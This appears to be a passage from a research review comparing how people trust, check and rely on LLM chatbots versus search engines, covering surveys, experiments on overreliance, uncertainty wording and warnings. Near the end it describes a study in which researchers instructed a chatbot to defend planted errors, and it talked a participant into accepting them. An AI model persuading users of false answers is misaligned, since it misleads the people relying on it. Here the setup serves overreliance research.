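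A chatbot's single answer can also hide disagreement among its sources. Suppose three websites each have an 80% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, independently of one another. All three agree 52% of the time, and when they do, they are right 98% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority is right only 80% of the time. A chatbot that reads all three and reports the majority view is right 90% of the time, but its user can't tell from the answer whether the sites agreed. Someone who opens all three pages can see when they disagree and knows to look further.

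This example makes search engines look somewhat better than they are. Real websites copy from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence, and a user who opens only the first page won't see any disagreement. A chatbot can also mention that its sources conflict.

AI summaries in search results blur the line between chatbots and search engines. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults said they saw these summaries at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 65% a year earlier. The share who said they saw them often rose from 45% to 59%. Summaries may have become more common, or people may have become better at noticing them. Either way, some people who answer survey questions about their trust in Google will be thinking of a page that begins with text from an LLM.

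### What people say about the two tools

For *Choosing Between an LLM versus Search for Learning* (2024), Divekar, Guerra and colleagues interviewed 20 students at a US business school who had just used a chatbot and a search engine. Each student had used one tool to learn how the internet works and the other to learn how the electricity grid works, spending up to 10 minutes on each topic.

Some students trusted Google more because they could choose their sources. One used two government websites and avoided Wikipedia because its text can change. Another noticed a page from HP, a company they knew, and said that with ChatGPT "you don't get a chance" to choose.

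But being able to choose among search results doesn't mean that people choose well. One student started with the first link because Google seemed to recommend it, so Google's ranking determined where the student started. Others found the number of results overwhelming or doubted that they were picking the right ones, and one distrusted Google because of the ads at the top.

The students' trust in ChatGPT also depended on what they already knew. One trusted it on topics they had some background in, but not when it was their only source, because "you can never tell if it's wrong or not". Another thought it could hardly be wrong about how the internet works, because so much has been written about it.

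Several students used the tools together, much like the people in Yazan and colleagues' survey who used both daily. One got keywords from ChatGPT and then looked them up on Google. Divekar and colleagues reported every theme that added something new, even if only one student raised it, so the interviews show what reasons people have but not how common each one is.

Jung, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do We Trust ChatGPT as much as Google Search and Wikipedia?*, held a focus group and interviews with 14 people and found that not all of them trusted ChatGPT as much as the other two. Their trust depended mainly on "perceived gatekeeping", roughly the belief that someone screens the information, and on how complete the information seemed. Gatekeeping is a better reason to trust Wikipedia, where volunteers correct errors, than to trust a search engine. Search engines try to rank authoritative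 pages higher, but nobody checks every page they list.

People say they care more about seeing sources when more is at stake. Worledge and colleagues also surveyed 200 people, split evenly among four generations. Those who had used both tools preferred search engines for high-stakes questions, and LLMs for less important questions that needed a lot of research. They liked search engines for their reliability, the variety of sources and knowing where information came from, and LLMs for convenience and personalized answers. But the survey asked about LLMs without citations, and most chatbot answers now include them.

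A more recent UK survey also found that people trusted online search more than LLMs. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) asked 2,002 adults in December 2025 how much they trusted six sources of information, with each person rating the sources on two of six topics. People generally trusted LLMs less than experts, online search, and friends and family, but more than newspapers and television, and much more than social media. The one exception was climate change, on which they trusted LLMs more than friends and family.

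On topics other than personal relationships, 63% (elections) to 71% (public services) of respondents trusted LLMs at least somewhat, but only 16% to 24% trusted them "very much".

These figures probably overstate the UK public's trust, because the researchers recruited people from a website where volunteers take surveys. Of the participants, 93% had used an LLM, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC. About 68% used one at least weekly, compared with 35% in the Ipsos study, and these regular users had between 3.3 and 4.5 times the odds of trusting LLMs. If their odds were four times as high on health questions, about 57% of a sample with 35% weekly users would trust LLMs on health, instead of 67%.

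People are more skeptical when asked about news. The Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research center at the University of Oxford, surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its Digital News Report. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, 37% of respondents trusted news overall, 32% trusted news from search engines, and 20% trusted news in AI answers. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reports that in the UK, only 6% trusted AI answers.

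Americans seem skeptical of AI search more generally. *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search* (Jarboe, 2026) describes a YouGov survey in which the US ranked last of 19 markets for trust in AI search, and trust in search engines was 40 percentage points higher.

### Attitudes to AI summaries

Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports on an August 2025 survey of 5,153 US adults. Of those who had seen AI summaries, 53% had at least some trust in them, including only 6% who trusted them a lot, and 46% had little or none. One in five found them extremely or very useful, and another 52% found them somewhat useful.

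Results from other countries are similar. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* found that across six countries, 50% of people who saw AI search answers trusted them. A third said they consistently clicked through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never did.

In *Google users are less likely to click on links*, Lieb (2025) analyzed browsing data on Google searches from March 2025 and found that people who saw an AI summary were less likely to click on a link to another website than people who didn't. This suggests that summaries reduce clicking, but part of the difference may come from the searches themselves. Google doesn't show a summary for every search, and a question with a short factual answer may need no click anyway.

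According to iMEdD Lab, a Greek journalism organization, the Digital News Report found that 4% of respondents always or often click through to news sites from chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines. GIJN gives a figure of 42% for chatbots, but only among chatbot users. The two chatbot figures are consistent if the 4% is a share of all respondents. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, and 42% of that 10% is about 4% of everyone. The gap between 4% and 19% may therefore mostly reflect how few people get news from chatbots.

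All of these click rates are also self-reported, and logs of actual use show few clicks on a chatbot's references.

### Decisions made with each tool

In *ChatGPT vs. Google* (2023), Xu, Feng and Chen randomly assigned people to use either a ChatGPT-like tool or a Google-like one. The ChatGPT group finished their tasks faster and did about as well overall, but did worse on fact-checking tasks. They also rated the quality of the information more highly, although the two groups trusted their tools about equally.

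Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when the LLM is wrong in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. In spring 2023, they recruited 90 people in the US and asked them to imagine running a delivery service in a city. In each of five tasks, participants chose which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length, because such a car is good for carrying packages and easy to park.

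Some participants used a search engine built on Bing's results. The others used a tool running on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences, gave no links and didn't use earlier questions as context. Participants had to search at least once per task and could search up to 10 times.

The first four tasks were routine. The fifth included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner because GPT-3.5 tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the car with more space appear to have less.

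| | Ordinary search | LLM tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Searches per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choice on routine tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Right choice on the misleading task | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (out of 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

People with the LLM tool took about half as long as those with the search engine and asked more complicated questions, often requesting the whole comparison at once. The two groups were about equally accurate on routine tasks, and the 3-point difference could easily be due to chance. On the misleading task, the LLM group was right about half as often as the search group.

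Of the 51 people with the LLM tool, 27 got a wrong answer from it on the last task, and all 27 chose the wrong car. The other 24 got accurate answers and chose the right car. None of the 27 asked again about either car. The mistake was hard to spot because the wrong figure was a plausible measurement.

The accuracy of the answers depended on how people asked. Most of those who asked only one question and got a wrong answer had pasted in the question from the instructions. All 11 people who asked four or more questions got accurate answers. The tool could handle a complicated question in one go, which saved people time but also made them more likely to get a wrong answer.

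The LLM group rated their results as no less reliable than the search group did, so those whom the tool misled evidently hadn't noticed.

This experiment is better evidence of harm than most studies of overreliance, because the search group shows how people would have done without the LLM. But GPT-3.5 answered from memory, while the search engine led people to pages with the cars' measurements. Some of the gap may come from the lack of web retrieval rather than from giving one answer instead of several sources. A current chatbot would probably look up the measurements and link to them, and links can reduce agreement with wrong answers.

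### Marking the figures a model is unsure of

In their second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a warning would help. All 120 participants used an LLM tool, this time running on GPT-3, for two routine tasks and a misleading one. One group saw plain answers, a second saw measurements highlighted in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third saw these red highlights plus green ones on the other measurements.

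On the misleading task, 26% of people who saw plain answers chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlights and 58% of those who saw both colors. Accuracy on the routine tasks was high in all three groups.

The highlights worked mainly by getting people to ask follow-up questions. People with highlights who began by asking for the full comparison asked a meaningful follow-up question in 5 of 24 cases on the second task, where the answers were mostly right, and in 15 of 31 cases on the misleading task. Of the 19 people without highlights who asked for the full comparison on both tasks, only two followed up on either. The highlights therefore made people check more when they had reason to, though in about half the cases on the misleading task they still didn't follow up.

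Following up was unusually effective in this study because the researchers had given GPT-3 the correct measurements for every question except the first one on the misleading task, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figures. Outside the laboratory, a chatbot may well repeat its mistake. The highlights were also more informative than they might be elsewhere, because the researchers designed the tasks so that wrong figures usually came with low confidence.

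Highlighting errors didn't clearly make people think less of the tool. Average reliability ratings were 4.1 out of 5 with plain answers, 3.8 with red highlights and 4.0 with both colors, and these differences could be due to chance.

### Ratings of the answers themselves

Some experiments ask people to rate answers but don't test what they do with them. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Trusting the Search*, had 21 people, mostly young adults, look up answers to health questions. Each person used Google for three questions and ChatGPT (GPT-4 without web access) for three others. Trust in the information averaged 4.05 for ChatGPT and 3.77 for Google on a five-point scale.

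In interviews, participants praised ChatGPT's clear structure and direct answers, and many complained about commercial content in Google's results. But one participant stopped fully trusting ChatGPT after checking references it had given and finding them all wrong. Another disliked ChatGPT's overconfidence, because health questions rarely have simple answers.

Participants trusted ChatGPT more than Google, but they intended to use the two about equally for health information, with average scores of 3.52 for ChatGPT and 3.57 for Google. The researchers didn't measure whether the answers were accurate.

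*Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of a text's label separately from the effect of the text itself. In July 2023, 606 people read short texts about the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. Depending on their group, they saw the texts on a ChatGPT page, on a Wikipedia page or with no branding. On each kind of page, half of the texts came from Wikipedia and half from ChatGPT.

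The kind of page made no clear difference to trustworthiness, which had a median rating of 4.25 out of 5 in all three groups. Who had written the text didn't clearly affect trustworthiness either, but people found ChatGPT's texts clearer and more engaging. They also read these texts about 5% faster and answered questions about them equally well.

The texts were accurate and uncontroversial, so readers had little reason to wonder who had written them. Each person also saw only one kind of page. A reader who saw the same text on both kinds might have preferred Wikipedia, because the comparison would draw attention to the source.

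Constable, Rajsic and colleagues (2025), in *The paradox of information abundance*, hid the source of the answers from participants. Participants typed in 20 queries and read answers from ChatGPT or from Google's featured snippets, which are short passages that Google copies from web pages. Some queries asked for trivia, such as the largest city in Venezuela, and others asked how to do something, such as stand on a surfboard.

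For the how-to queries, people found ChatGPT's answers more trustworthy and informative than Google's, but they did better on a surprise multiple-choice test about Google's answers. The researchers suggest that fluent text can make people feel they have learned more than they have. ChatGPT's answers were also more detailed, which may also have lowered scores by giving people more to remember.

### Why surveys and experiments disagree

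Survey respondents usually rank search engines above chatbots, but people who read a chatbot's answer often rate it at least as highly as what Google or Wikipedia provides. Much of this conflict comes from differences in what the studies asked.

Survey respondents rate a tool in general and may recall stories about invented facts, while participants in an experiment have a clear, well-organized answer in front of them. Someone can reasonably believe that Google is more reliable overall and still find a particular ChatGPT answer convincing. Sun and colleagues' participants similarly trusted ChatGPT's information more but were no more inclined to use it for health questions.

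Trust ratings also depend on who is surveyed. In the Digital News Report, 20% of all respondents trusted AI answers, but The Decoder reports 44% among active users. If these users are the 10% who get news from chatbots each week, about 17% of everyone else trusted AI answers. Experience with chatbots may increase trust, or people who already trust them may use them more. Participants in experiments have just used a chatbot or read its text, so their ratings may be closer to those of regular users than to those of the public.

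In Enock and Margetts's UK survey, 63% of respondents trusted LLMs at least somewhat for information about elections, while only 6% of the Digital News Report's UK respondents trusted AI answers for news. Nearly everyone in Enock and Margetts's sample had used an LLM, and "somewhat" is easy to agree to, but only 4% of people in the UK use chatbots for news, according to Press Gazette. These differences probably explain most of the gap, so neither figure is a good measure of trust in chatbots on factual questions in general.

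ChatGPT got its best ratings for explanations and instructions, since a short search snippet leaves out many of the steps. People say they prefer search for news and high-stakes questions, where they want to know who is making a claim.

Some of the evidence is also out of date. Students in Divekar and colleagues' study complained that ChatGPT didn't give them direct links, but many chatbots now do. Google now shows AI summaries, so someone who says in 2026 that they prefer Google may mean that they read those summaries.

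People don't always use the source they trust most. Enock and Margetts suggest that people may choose one they trust enough if it is easier to reach. Frequent use doesn't show a preference either. Most Americans get news from search engines at least sometimes, but Reed notes that relatively few call search their preferred source. Surveys of trust are therefore probably a better guide to where people would like to look up something important than to where they actually look or whether they accept what they find.

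### Which tool is more accurate?

The accuracy of chatbots and search engines is hard to compare. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, tested chatbots, search engines and AI summaries on foreign falsehoods. Huo reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked them. The title of Huo's article suggests that chatbots may be better than search engines, so people who trust search engines more may be trusting the less accurate tool for this kind of falsehood.

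The result is narrower than the title suggests. Researchers running such a test must already know which claims are false, so someone has often published a correction that a chatbot can find online. A chatbot might do worse with a mistake that nobody has written about, such as a wrong figure for a car's cargo space.

A list of search results is also hard to score, because it doesn't show whether a claim is true. If the top page repeats a falsehood and the next one debunks it, a tester has to decide whether the search engine passed. A user who reads only the top page will be misinformed, but reading both may prevent that.

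Comparing the decisions people make with each tool avoids this problem. In Spatharioti and colleagues' first experiment, people with the LLM tool saved about 1.8 minutes per question. Suppose the two tools are equally good on routine questions and one question in ten is misleading. Over 100 questions, someone using the LLM tool would save about three hours and make about five more mistakes. If only one question in a hundred were misleading, they would save the same amount of time and make about one more mistake every 200 questions.

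Saving three hours may be worth five extra mistakes when someone is settling arguments about films, but not when they are looking up drug doses. Worledge and colleagues' respondents seem to have made a similar judgment when they chose search for high-stakes questions. But the right choice also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, and the people misled by GPT-3.5's answers about the 4Runner did not know those answers were wrong.

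## When people check answers, and what helps them rely well

Someone who can't see that an answer is wrong needs some other reason to check it. Under the rule for choosing between accepting, checking and overriding, good reasons to check are that the stakes are high, that the person is unsure which answer is right, and that checking takes little effort.

Habit can override these reasons. In *The Decision to Verify*, most people opened web pages either for every question or for none. Researchers have therefore studied what prompts people to check an answer and whether designers can change how people respond to it.

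### Researchers checking answers for their own work

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 11 doctoral students and five postdoctoral researchers use chatbots for academic tasks they had already planned, such as finding papers or summarizing an article. The participants worked for 30 minutes while saying what they were thinking. They learned only afterward that the study was about checking answers.

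Participants often checked an answer when it conflicted with something they knew. Two participants checked when the chatbot seemed to credit a claim to the wrong source, and one of them also checked when it merged two items from a list in the original paper. Some grew suspicious of the wording, for example when a bold claim had no reference or a summary didn't sound like the paper's authors.

The stakes affected when people checked answers. Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for a paper, a thesis or other research. This saves effort if they never use most of what they read, but by the time they need a claim, they may have forgotten whether they checked it. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that people who put off checking may never do it.

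Six participants noticed mistakes and let them pass. One saw that the chatbot had written "GPT-4" instead of "GPT-4V", the version that can interpret images, and decided it made no difference. The same person did check where a paper's data came from, because understanding the data was the purpose of the task. This choice of what to check roughly matches the rule.

Other decisions are harder to defend. One participant who had previously received inaccurate quotations from the chatbot checked a new one and found both halves in the same paragraph of the paper. They didn't check the next two, although one accurate quotation is weak evidence that others are accurate. References in academic format reassured some people and worried others, who had seen chatbots invent them. Nine participants said they didn't trust LLMs but used them anyway because they were useful.

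Participants checked answers by opening cited pages, looking up papers and authors in Google Scholar, searching the original text for a claim, and asking the chatbot for better sources. Some compared several chatbots. One tested a formula by working through the chatbot's example in a programming tool.

These checks had mixed results. One participant asked three times for sources on a new research topic and got invented references and the same two links. Another searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found nothing until they removed the word "theory". A third opened a link to a paper that the tool had wrongly labeled a systematic review, believed the label and discarded the paper, which might have been useful.

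Chatbots also often repeated the user's question in their first paragraph, which made the rest seem relevant. A participant looking for papers about storytelling in design had to reread the conversation to discover that the chatbot hadn't really suggested any.

This evidence probably makes people look more careful than they are. Academic researchers check sources as part of their job, and thinking aloud misses the answers people accept without a thought. The study also didn't score participants' final beliefs, so it can't show how often their checks led to the truth.

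### Checking health information

In a survey of 297 people by Yun and Bickmore (2025), 63 had used a chatbot for health information. Of those 63, 12 said they cross-checked what they read and 30 said they followed the advice. With so few users, the true rates could easily be anywhere from 11% to 30% for cross-checking and from 36% to 60% for following the advice.

People checked and followed advice from chatbots less often than advice from search engines, health websites, forums and social media. Someone who doesn't plan to act on an answer has little reason to check it, so the low rate of checking doesn't necessarily show carelessness. At least 20 of the chatbot users must have neither checked the advice nor followed it, but at least 18 followed it without cross-checking. The survey covered advice as well as facts and relied on people's memories of what they did, so it is only a loose guide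 to how people treat factual answers.

### Wrong answers that fit expectations

People have less reason to check an answer that matches what they expect. *The Chat-Chamber Effect* (Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos, 2025) offers this as part of an explanation for why people believed false answers about politicians. In the study, 114 people in India and Ireland looked up how many openly LGBTQIA+ politicians had held various offices, and when they were elected. Of the participants, 59 used ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 and 55 used Google.

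ChatGPT users got 20% of the answers right in India and 7% in Ireland. Google users got 93% right in India and 51% in Ireland. Among participants the researchers then interviewed, only two of the 11 ChatGPT users had verified their answers, compared with 10 of the 12 Google users.

One person read that India's parliament had four openly LGBTQIA+ members, when it had none, and said this "felt normal" because acceptance was growing where they lived. Another believed a false claim that an Irish politician was gay, partly because the politician had supported LGBTQIA+ causes. The researchers list this second person as one of the two who verified their answers, so whatever check they made didn't correct the mistake.

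A third person had never heard of the politician ChatGPT named, but reasoned that the supposed election in 2021 fell within its training data, "so this must be true". However, chatbots also make mistakes about events before their training cutoff. In contrast, a participant who doubted a claim about a politician from their own state searched Google and corrected the answer.

Jacob and colleagues call it the Chat-Chamber effect when people accept false information that fits their views without checking it. The interviews make this plausible, but the study didn't compare wrong answers that fitted people's views with wrong answers that didn't. Many of the wrong answers also don't seem to fit the views of a group that expected growing acceptance. On one question, 16 of the 22 wrong answers said that India had never elected an openly LGBTQIA+ member of a state legislature.

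The difference in checking between the two groups is also partly due to the study's design. The researchers told ChatGPT users not to use other services during the task and invited them to verify their answers at the end. Google users usually had to compare several pages to find an answer.

People can reasonably skip checking an answer that matches their expectation, but only if the expectation is specific. Someone who remembers that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 has evidence that a chatbot's answer of 1932 is right. A general belief that acceptance of LGBTQIA+ people is growing in India is almost no evidence that its parliament has four openly LGBTQIA+ members, since one or none would fit that belief equally well.

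### When checking helps and when it misleads

A year before the experiments on links, some of the same researchers tested what happens when people have to look things up for themselves. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people in the US answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. These answers, half of which were wrong, came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023.

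People without the AI used their own internet searches for about 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for people who saw the AI's plain answers. When the AI was wrong, people with it were right 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people without it. When the AI was right, people with it were right 88.5% of the time, compared with 77.9% for people without it. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate system, seeing its answers would improve their accuracy on average once the system was right more than about 75% of the time.

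Searching therefore helped people fairly well on these medical questions, but it can also mislead them. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity* that searching online to evaluate false news could increase belief in it by about 20%. The effect was concentrated among people whose search engines returned lower-quality information. According to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*, 3,006 people rated recent news stories, and those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate false claims as true. Four repetitions of the experiment gave consistent results.

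Poor search results can have this effect because many pages may repeat a recent false story while few correct it. People who search for the story's wording will tend to find the pages that repeat it. Several such pages can look like independent confirmation even if they all copied the same source.

The searcher's expectations matter too. Suppose someone thinks a story has a 30% chance of being true. They expect a search to find a supporting page 90% of the time if the story is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Finding a supporting page should then raise their estimate to 66%, and finding none should lower it to 5%.

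If those expectations are correct, searching will lower their average belief in false stories from 30% to 17%. But if searches for false stories actually find a supporting page 60% of the time, people will trust those pages too much, and their average belief will rise to 42%. Someone who knew about the 60% rate would trust those pages less and end up at 27%, only slightly below the starting 30%.

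Searching also increased belief in *true* stories from low-quality sources, although Aslett and colleagues found inconsistent evidence of this effect for true stories from mainstream sources. Searching may therefore make people more likely to believe some stories, whether or not they are true, without making them better at telling true from false.

These experiments tested news stories, which differ from many chatbot mistakes. If a chatbot invents an opening date for a bridge, few web pages are likely to repeat it, so a search should usually expose the mistake. Searching is riskier when the chatbot copied the mistake from a web page, because the search may find the same page.

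### Expressions of uncertainty

A chatbot that says it is unsure gives people a reason to check its answer. Kim and colleagues showed one group first-person wording such as "I'm not sure, but it seems..." and another group impersonal wording such as "It's unclear, but it seems like...". In both groups, the researchers randomly chose half of the AI's answers to express uncertainty, so people could not use the wording to tell which answers were wrong.

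The table shows how often people gave the right answer in each group.

| Wording | AI right, plain answer | AI right, unsure answer | AI wrong, plain answer | AI wrong, unsure answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Both wordings reduced overreliance but also made people reject some right answers. First-person wording raised accuracy by 8 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 when the AI was right. Impersonal wording raised it by 15 and lowered it by 12. Based on these figures, adding uncertain wording to answers at random would raise accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 74% of the time with first-person wording, or 57% with impersonal wording. The figures come from an exploratory analysis, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

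People who saw the AI express uncertainty in the first person got 72.8% of all questions right, compared with 63.9% for people who saw only plain answers. With impersonal wording, people got 67.9% right, a gain that could be due to chance. First-person wording may have done better because it made people warier of the AI's other answers too. When the AI was wrong but sounded sure, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the plain-answer group.

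In the first-person group, unsure answers also led more people to report searching the internet themselves, 34% compared with 23% for plain answers. Most people thought the AI was unsure because it couldn't answer the question or had found conflicting information. But a few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem human, which gave them less reason to check.

People in the first-person group rated their intention to use the system at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw plain answers. A company could therefore lose users by adding wording that helps them answer more accurately.

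Adding expressions of uncertainty at random is a harsh test of whether they help, because a useful system would express doubt mainly when it was likely to be wrong. Later experiments came closer to this. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of answers to the model's confidence, readers became better at judging the answers. In Spatharioti and colleagues' search experiment, highlighting low-confidence figures led more people to the right choice. Expressing uncertainty is more likely to help when it singles out the answers that need checking.

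### Risk messages about health answers

A general warning may be easy to ignore, as the one in the German chatbot experiment apparently was. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more detailed warning on 500 US adults in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*.

A comparison group saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes". Everyone else read cards that each described a risk, gave an example conversation, and explained what was wrong with the AI's reply. The cards covered either general risks or risks specific to health, and some people also read about how LLMs work. All participants then saw the same five health conversations with a chatbot and rated their trust in AI for health information.

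Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 among people who read the cards and 3.13 in the comparison group. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones. Explaining how LLMs work made no clear difference. The cards also shifted people's preferences from chatbots toward search engines for medical questions.

The cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to use an LLM, although the researchers had expected them to. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance. In written comments, many people said they should be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how.

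Lower confidence may not be a bad result, because some people had good reason to become less sure. In the comparison group, those who knew least about LLMs trusted them most and were surest about when to use them. Among people who knew least, the cards brought trust and confidence closer to the levels of people who knew more. However, the knowledge test had only two questions.

Zhou and colleagues didn't measure whether people accepted right or wrong answers, so the cards might have reduced overreliance, made people reject good answers, or changed only what they said about AI. Participants gave their ratings soon after reading examples of AI mistakes, and the effect may fade. If a lasting fall in trust affected all answers equally, it would help people using an unreliable chatbot but harm those using a very accurate one.

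### Answers adapted to the user's trust

A single warning won't suit both people who trust a chatbot too much and people who trust it too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) instead changed what the AI showed people according to how much they trusted it at that moment.

For each of 30 problems, participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's answer with a confidence score, and gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Some participants answered school science questions with two options, and others were doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. In most experiments, the AI was a simulation that was right on 71% or 64% of the problems.

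Doctors' trust in the AI predicted which kind of mistake they made when they initially disagreed with its diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, they accepted its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When the AI was right, they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% if it was higher.

The adapted system added an explanation supporting the AI's answer when trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. One test used a real model, the small LLaMA-3.1-8B. For science questions, 30 people used an adapted version and 30 used an ordinary one. The table covers moments of low or high trust.

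| | Ordinary version | Adapted version |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong AI answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answers that were right | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Adapting to trust therefore reduced both overreliance and underreliance. It doesn't seem to have reduced one by increasing the other, since the sum of the two error rates across these moments fell from 83.5 to 68.2 percentage points. In the simulated experiments, showing supporting explanations with every answer worked less well and made the doctors less accurate.

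A simpler change, making people wait 10 seconds before giving a final answer, also reduced overreliance and improved accuracy when trust was high. Showing the message "The AI is thinking..." when trust was low didn't help, and the AI wasn't doing any extra work.

Some of the improvement may come from comparing different people, because the adapted answers could change people's trust in the AI and therefore whose answers counted as given at moments of low or high trust. High trust is also not necessarily a mistake, since a person who trusts a very accurate chatbot may do worse after reading reasons to doubt it.

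The method is also hard to use outside an experiment. Someone who asks a chatbot who built a bridge doesn't normally learn the right answer afterward or rate their trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from how often the AI and the user had been right, among other things. Their best estimate accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in reported trust, and none of their methods reliably detected when trust was low or high.

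### Signs of overreliance in behavior

A system might instead detect overreliance from what people do with an answer. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 77 people used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarize an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted plausible errors in its answers, including 11 in the article summary and 20 in the travel information. They recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and copying, and measured overreliance mainly by how many planted errors appeared in people's work.

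Five patterns distinguished people who accepted more errors from those who accepted fewer:

- **Copying:** When planning the trip, people who overrelied more copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who overrelied less did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text.
- **Reading the task:** People who overrelied less were more likely to read the instructions or article closely at the start.
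- **Going back to the chatbot:** When ranking equipment, people who overrelied more switched between the task and the chatbot three or four times in 10 seconds. Others read its answer once and then did the ranking themselves.
- **Editing:** When summarizing the article, people who overrelied more scrolled quickly and pasted large blocks of text. Others made small changes to particular words and sentences.
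- **Hesitating:** Some people who overrelied more paused for a long time and then asked the chatbot a follow-up question.

The last pattern shows that doubt can lead to a useless check. One participant questioned the chatbot's ranking, discussed the disagreement with it, and reported that "it convinced me". The researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors, so asking it again couldn't reveal those errors.

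These findings are correlations, and some rest on few people, with only nine participants showing the hesitating pattern. The researchers also divided each session into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, so one person could contribute many almost identical examples. Each task had a 15-minute limit, and people in a hurry may copy more and check less regardless of what they think of the chatbot.

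Liu and colleagues suggest that when a user copies heavily, a system could highlight names and numbers and find sources for them. They didn't test this or any other response, so we don't know whether acting on signs such as copying would reduce overreliance or make people reject right answers. People behave much the same whether the answer they paste is right or wrong. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and people are equally likely to paste a right answer or a wrong one, 95 of every 100 warnings triggered by pasting will be about right answers, and users may soon learn to ignore them.
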